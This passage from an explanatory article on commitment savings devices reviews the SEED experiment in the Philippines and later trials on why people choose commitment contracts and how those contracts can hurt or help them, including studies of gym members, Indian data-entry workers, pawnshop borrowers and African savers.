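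"Tying Odysseus to the Mast" checks the survey answers by comparing the savings clients reported at the Green Bank with the bank's own records. The errors were no different in the SEED group, so the answers were probably noisy rather than biased. However, respondents could report only the savings they knew about, which might not include a husband's private savings.

### What happened after the first year

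The journal article, published in May 2006, concluded that the account had produced a lasting change in savings. By December of that year, Ashraf and colleagues had bank records for 32 months, and they reported a much smaller effect in the working-paper version of *Female Empowerment*. Among the 1,629 clients who took part in both surveys, the effect of the offer on savings was 388 pesos (a 72 percent increase) after 12 months and 173 pesos (32 percent) after 32 months. The researchers describe the later effect as no longer statistically significant.

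The standard errors were 267 pesos at 12 months and 318 at 32 months, so in this slightly smaller sample the earlier effect was not significant either. The estimate fell by 215 pesos between the two dates, which is less than either standard error. The effect probably faded, but the data are also consistent with it having lasted in full or disappeared. The results for men and women show how unstable the averages are. The estimate for women rose from 170 to 571 pesos, while the estimate for men went from a gain of 730 to a loss of 464.

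Ashraf and colleagues offer several explanations for the decline. Clients may have found ways around the commitment over time, either by returning to old habits or because a spouse regained control of the money. Another possible reason is that the bank did nothing to promote SEED after the first visit. If each client has some small chance of giving up the account in any month, total use will shrink unless something brings people back. The researchers propose continued marketing, asking clients to make an active decision to renew, or making regular deposits the default.

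The version of *Female Empowerment* that Ashraf and colleagues published in 2010 omits the 32-month result. Its introduction still mentions bank data collected after two and a half years, but the only savings figure it gives is the 81 percent rise after one year. For the results on household assets and crowd-out, it refers to a separate 2008 working paper subtitled "Challenges of sustaining commitment." Someone who read only the two journal articles would not know that the estimated effect had fallen by more than half.

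### Whether clients were better off

Saving more did not necessarily make clients better off, and Ashraf and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous. A client may have to borrow or go without in an emergency that the contract does not cover. The risk was greatest for the 56 clients who had not reached their amount-based goal after a year, since their savings had no release date. The harm was probably small in most cases because the typical account held little money.

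The offer also made people feel worse about their spending. In the survey a year later, the SEED group agreed more strongly than the control group that they often regretted spending money and wished they had the discipline to save it. The difference was significant at the 1 percent level. The marketing group did not differ significantly from the control group, so a talk about saving may not have been enough to cause the regret. The increase in regret was clearer among men than among women.

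Ashraf and colleagues suggest that the regret came from the large majority who turned the account down or never used it, and that those who used it may have felt none. They could not test this directly, because clients chose for themselves whether to use the account. If they are right, some naive clients may have learned from the offer that they had a problem without getting help to solve it. Ashraf and colleagues wonder whether more clients would have accepted a second offer after learning this about themselves, but the bank never made one during the trial.

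## Later experiments on who chooses commitment and whether it helps

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 studies that measured take-up of commitment devices in savings, health, work and other areas. On average, 45 percent of people accepted contracts that, like SEED, removed options, and 37 percent accepted contracts that threatened a penalty. Economists usually treat such figures as evidence that people know about their own present bias. Only 17 of the 33 studies mention that people might accept for another reason, such as confusion or a wish to please the researchers.

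### Why people accept

Carrera and colleagues tested the usual reading on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked members to choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so a member with no self-control problem has no reason to prefer it. Even so, 49 percent chose it. The share was 64 percent when the target was 8 visits and 32 percent when it was 16.

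The researchers also offered members the opposite choice, between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went 11 times or fewer. The conditional payment was chosen by 31 percent, while 34 percent committed to fewer than 8 visits and 27 percent to fewer than 16. Some people may want to exercise less, but a desire for self-control can't explain taking both contracts. Of those who committed to at least 12 visits, 43 percent also committed to 11 or fewer, and people who took one contract were more likely than average to take the other.

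Carelessness does not explain this well. Only 3.5 percent of members failed an attention check, and 95 percent answered two arithmetic questions correctly. Members who expected to visit often also thought they were likely to fulfill the contract for more visits and unlikely to fulfill the one for fewer, so they had not confused the two contracts.

Carrera and colleagues argue that people value unfamiliar contracts with considerable random error. These errors can raise take-up even if they don't favor acceptance. If only 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly, 4.5 percent of people will accept because they want it and 9.5 percent will accept by mistake. Take-up is then 14 percent, and about two thirds of it is mistaken. The overlap at the gym would arise if people who are especially prone to error tend to accept both kinds of contract,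 or if some people habitually say yes to whatever a researcher offers.

This could also resolve the puzzle of why take-up is so high. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015), Laibson used numerical examples to argue that even people who understand their present bias should seldom want a commitment if the future is uncertain. Carrera and colleagues proved a more general version. In one of their cases, the immediate cost of a gym visit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the later benefit is 0.8, a member wants in advance to go whenever the cost is below 0.8. If she believes her β is 0.8, she expects to go only when the cost is below 0.64, so on 16 percent of all days she expects to skip a visit she wanted in advance to make.

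A fine of 0.2, payable later, would get her to the gym on exactly the right days. But she would have to pay it on the 20 percent of days when the cost of going is above 0.8 and she is right to stay home. The fines would average 0.04 per day, while the extra visits would gain her only about 0.013. No other fine would leave her better off than having none.

The gym members had present bias and, on average, were partly aware of it. To measure this separately from the contracts, Carrera and colleagues asked members how often they expected to go at various payments per visit, and how much money they would give up for those payments. A member with no self-control problem who expects to go 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she values it at more, she is willing to pay for an incentive to go more often. The researchers used these answers and actual attendance to estimate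 that members had an average β of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84. Without any payment, members expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times.

However, awareness of the problem had little to do with who accepted. Members who valued the push more, or who overestimated their attendance by more, were only slightly more likely to take the contracts for more visits. In the later rounds of the study, the researchers showed a random half of the members their past attendance and told them that earlier participants had overestimated theirs by about one visit a week. This lowered members' average believed β from 0.86 to 0.78, closer to the truth, and lowered take-up by 8 percentage points, from 52 percent among members not given the information. Many people had apparently accepted because they were too confident of reaching the target.

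### How far these doubts apply to SEED

Nobody offered SEED clients an account that committed them to save less, so we cannot measure how many accepted by mistake. The 28 percent take-up that Ashraf and colleagues found would imply a true demand of 23 percent if one choice in ten was a mistake, and 14 percent if one in five was. The home visit and the low opening deposit of 100 pesos might also have led people to say yes without wanting to restrict their withdrawals, and half of those who opened an account never added to it.

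Carrera and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen more carefully in the SEED experiment because the stakes were larger. That may be true of clients who went on to save thousands of pesos, but 100 pesos was less than a third of a day's income for the median household in the sample, while the $80 at the gym was about half a day's income for the average member's household.

Laibson's argument is weaker against SEED than against the gym contracts. SEED charged no fine, allowed withdrawals in some emergencies and let clients decide how much to deposit. A client unsure about the future could lock up a small sum and keep the rest within reach, so fairly high demand is less surprising. The few clients who renewed accounts with large balances had also done more than agree to a marketer's offer.

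Take-up did track present bias in *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015), a study of 102 data-entry workers in Mysore, India, who earned a fixed amount for each field they typed correctly. On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. They got their normal pay if they reached it and half if they missed it. Workers set a target 36 percent of the time, and doing so raised their output by about 6 percent. They missed only 2.6 percent of the targets they set.

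Kaur and colleagues measured present bias from workers' behavior on the job. They paid workers weekly and randomly assigned the payday. Output was 8 percent higher on payday than at the start of the pay week, when the reward was furthest away. A constant discount rate could explain this only if workers discounted the future by 4 percent a day. Workers whose output rose more than average on paydays were more likely to set targets. The gap grew with experience, reaching 20 percentage points after two months. Early on, many workers had just been trying the contracts out.

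Kaur and colleagues also found that choices between sums of money at different dates, like those in the SEED survey, did not predict either behavior well. The weak link between the SEED survey answers and take-up is therefore compatible with a real demand for self-control. But most SEED clients chose only once, about a product they had never used, and the Indian workers' choices were least informative in that situation.

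The study closest to a repeat of SEED suggests a different motive for choosing commitment. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) worked with another rural bank on Mindanao and offered some people an account with the same terms. Present-biased survey answers did not predict who accepted it, although the group was small and the estimate imprecise. People with more education, more aversion to risk and more say over household decisions were more likely to accept. There was weaker evidence that people who expected relatives, friends and neighbors to ask them for money were also more likely to accept. John thinks that many of those who accepted, nearly all women, wanted to protect their savings from other people. In SEED, a woman's share of household income, a rougher measure of her say at home, had not predicted take-up.

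### How a commitment can hurt the person who chose it

John was mainly interested in an account stricter than SEED's. The experiment began with 913 people in low- and middle-income neighborhoods, 94 percent of them women. A marketer offered everyone an ordinary account with 100 pesos already in it and a savings plan with a purpose, a target, a date and regular installments. A quarter were offered nothing more. Another quarter could also open an account with SEED's terms, and the remaining half could also open an installment account, which committed them to the deposits in their plan. Clients who fell three installments behind on this account had it closed and paid a penalty to charity. They chose the amount of the penalty when they signed up, with a minimum of 150 pesos for smaller goals and 250 for larger ones.

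Fewer people took up the installment account (27 percent, against 42 percent for the SEED-style account), but it raised savings much more. By the date in their plans, about four months later on average, people in the comparison group had saved an average of 27 pesos at the bank. Offering the SEED-style account raised that average by 148 pesos, and offering the installment account raised it by 429. The 429-peso figure is net of penalties and excludes two people with very large gains.

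Nevertheless, 63 of the 114 clients who opened an installment account (55 percent) defaulted and lost money. The other 51 completed their plans. More than half of the defaulters made no deposit after the first, and 31 lost everything they had put in.

Partial naivety can explain why someone would choose a penalty that costs her money without changing her behavior. Take the saver from the earlier example, whose β is 0.6 and who can have 200 units of satisfaction by spending now or 300 by waiting. On the day, waiting is worth 180 to her, so only an immediate penalty of more than 20 will stop her from spending. If she believes her β is 0.65, she expects waiting to be worth 195 and thinks any penalty above 5 will be enough. She chooses 10 rather than something much higher because illness or a lost job might force her to default. When the day comes, spending is worth 190 after the penalty and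 waiting is still worth 180, so she spends, as she would have without the contract, and is 10 worse off.

A fully naive saver would not have signed. A sophisticated saver would have chosen a penalty above 20, or not signed if the risk of a forced default was too high. The people most at risk are those who know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it. In John's experiment, 80 percent of clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

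The timing of the defaults also suggests that people chose badly. Thirty-one percent of clients stopped right after the opening deposit, while people in a later survey reported emergencies at a rate of about 3 percent a week. Defaults caused by bad luck should have been spread over the life of the plans. When the marketers returned and asked clients whether they wanted the account again, 71 percent of the defaulters declined.

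John's direct evidence for partial naivety is weaker. To measure self-knowledge, interviewers asked people to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. Among people who gave present-biased answers to the money questions, those who reported little temptation were more likely to accept the installment account and then default. But only about 17 percent of the sample gave present-biased answers, while 19 percent showed the opposite pattern, so many of the present-biased answers may have been random. The result also comes from only about 70 people. Clients with less say at home also defaulted more often, and some may have discovered after signing that their families objected to setting money aside every week.

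At the gym, Carrera and colleagues estimated that people who accepted a contract were worse off on average, by $7.91 for the 8-visit target, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16. They judged this by what members wanted in advance, which gives exercise its full value. The contracts did increase exercise: members who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it at random went about 3.5 more times in four weeks. But 35 percent of them missed the target and forfeited the $80. Counting only the health benefits and the effort of going, and ignoring who ends up with the forfeited money, offering the contract produced a gain of $1.21 per member. A simple payment of $1.90 per visit would have raised attendance by as much and produced a gain of $4.39.

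Losses on this scale are common. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2021), in *Appointments*, report that in the average study of financial commitments to healthier behavior, 65 percent of people lost the money they staked. In their own trial in Malawi, about half of 1,232 men wanted to stake $1.38 on getting an HIV test, and 59 percent of those allowed to do so lost the money.

SEED clients could not lose money in this way, because the lock held regardless of what they believed about their own β, and a client who stopped depositing paid no fine. But their savings could stay locked if they never reached their target. In John's version, 39 clients chose a target amount and only 2 reached it, and the bank could start charging dormancy fees after two years.

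### The lock or the label

John's experiment separates the effect of the lock from that of the named purpose better than the original did. Everyone with a savings plan had a purpose and a target, and the comparison group could save toward the target in an ordinary account but saved almost nothing. The SEED-style account raised savings by 148 pesos (standard error 41), so something about the lock seems to have mattered beyond the named purpose and the visit.

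The effect was small, however, and part of it was automatic. Opening an account required a deposit of 100 pesos, which marketers collected in person. With 42 percent take-up, these opening deposits alone account for about 40 of the 148 pesos. 79 percent of clients never made another deposit.

John points out that the effect comes to 33 pesos a month, almost the same as SEED's 34. The match is weak evidence that the effects are similar, because SEED's estimate was so imprecise that a wide range of results would have been consistent with it. John's comparison group also had a marketer's visit and a savings plan, so the closer equivalent is the difference between SEED's commitment and marketing groups, which was 24 pesos a month and not statistically significant.

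Two trials in Africa varied how strict the restriction was, and in both the looser version did better. In Kenya, Dupas and Robinson gave members of some savings groups a metal box with a padlock and key, and encouraged them to save for health expenses. Others got the same box, but research staff kept the key until the saver had enough for the health product she had chosen. *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* (2013) reports that the box people could open themselves raised spending on preventive health by about two thirds, while the locked one had no clear effect. Savers could not use the money in the locked box for other emergencies.

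In Uganda, Karlan and Linden compared two accounts that pupils used at school to save for educational expenses. One paid out in vouchers for school supplies, and the other in cash that families were supposed to spend on school but could spend on anything. According to *Loose Knots* (2017), the cash version attracted more savings and, when combined with meetings for parents, raised test scores. The voucher version had no detectable effect on savings or test scores.

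These results conflict with John's less than they seem to. The Kenyan box stood in the saver's home and the Ugandan program collected deposits at school, so even the looser versions made saving easy. John's clients had to take their money to a bank and received no reminders. A label may be enough when depositing is convenient and the money is slightly awkward to spend. Reminders and a little social pressure can also help considerably. In the Malawian trial, Derksen and colleagues offered some men an appointment for an HIV test, with a phone call two days before and no money at stake. The appointment offer raised the testing rate by 16 percentage points, from 11 percent in the control group, while the offer of a financial commitment raised it by 8.

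### People who turn commitment down

An ordinary trial of a commitment device cannot show what it would have done for people who refused it. DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, found a way to measure this with about 4,500 borrowers in Mexico City. Under the usual contract, a borrower hands over gold for a three-month loan and can repay at any time during the loan. If she has not repaid in full by the end, she loses both the gold and any payments she has made. This happened with 44 percent of loans, although borrowers on average put their chance of getting the gold back at 92 percent.

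The researchers randomly assigned borrowers to the usual contract, to a contract with three monthly installments and a 2 percent fee on late ones, or to a choice between the two. Only 11 percent of those given the choice picked the installment contract. Yet requiring that contract reduced the default rate by 7.7 percentage points and borrowers' average costs by 19 percent.

Comparing the three groups shows who benefited. In the group with a choice, only the 11 percent who wanted installments had them. In the group without a choice, everyone did. Any difference between these two groups must therefore come from the 89 percent who would refuse installments if given a choice. Dividing the difference by 0.89 gives the average effect on these people, a saving of 192 pesos each. DiTraglia and colleagues found no evidence that those who chose installments saved more than those who did not, though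 this comparison is less certain because so few people chose them.

Neither present bias nor overconfidence, as the researchers measured them, predicted who would choose installments. They think the most likely explanation is that borrowers who were sure of getting their gold back saw no use for a contract that would help them do so. Pawn loans are an extreme case because default is so common and expensive, and a late fee restricts people much less than a lock on their savings does. But if refusing SEED was as poor a guide to who would benefit as refusing installments was in Mexico City, some of the 72 percent who turned SEED down might have gained from it. We can't know how many from the experiment, because the bank required nobody to use the account.
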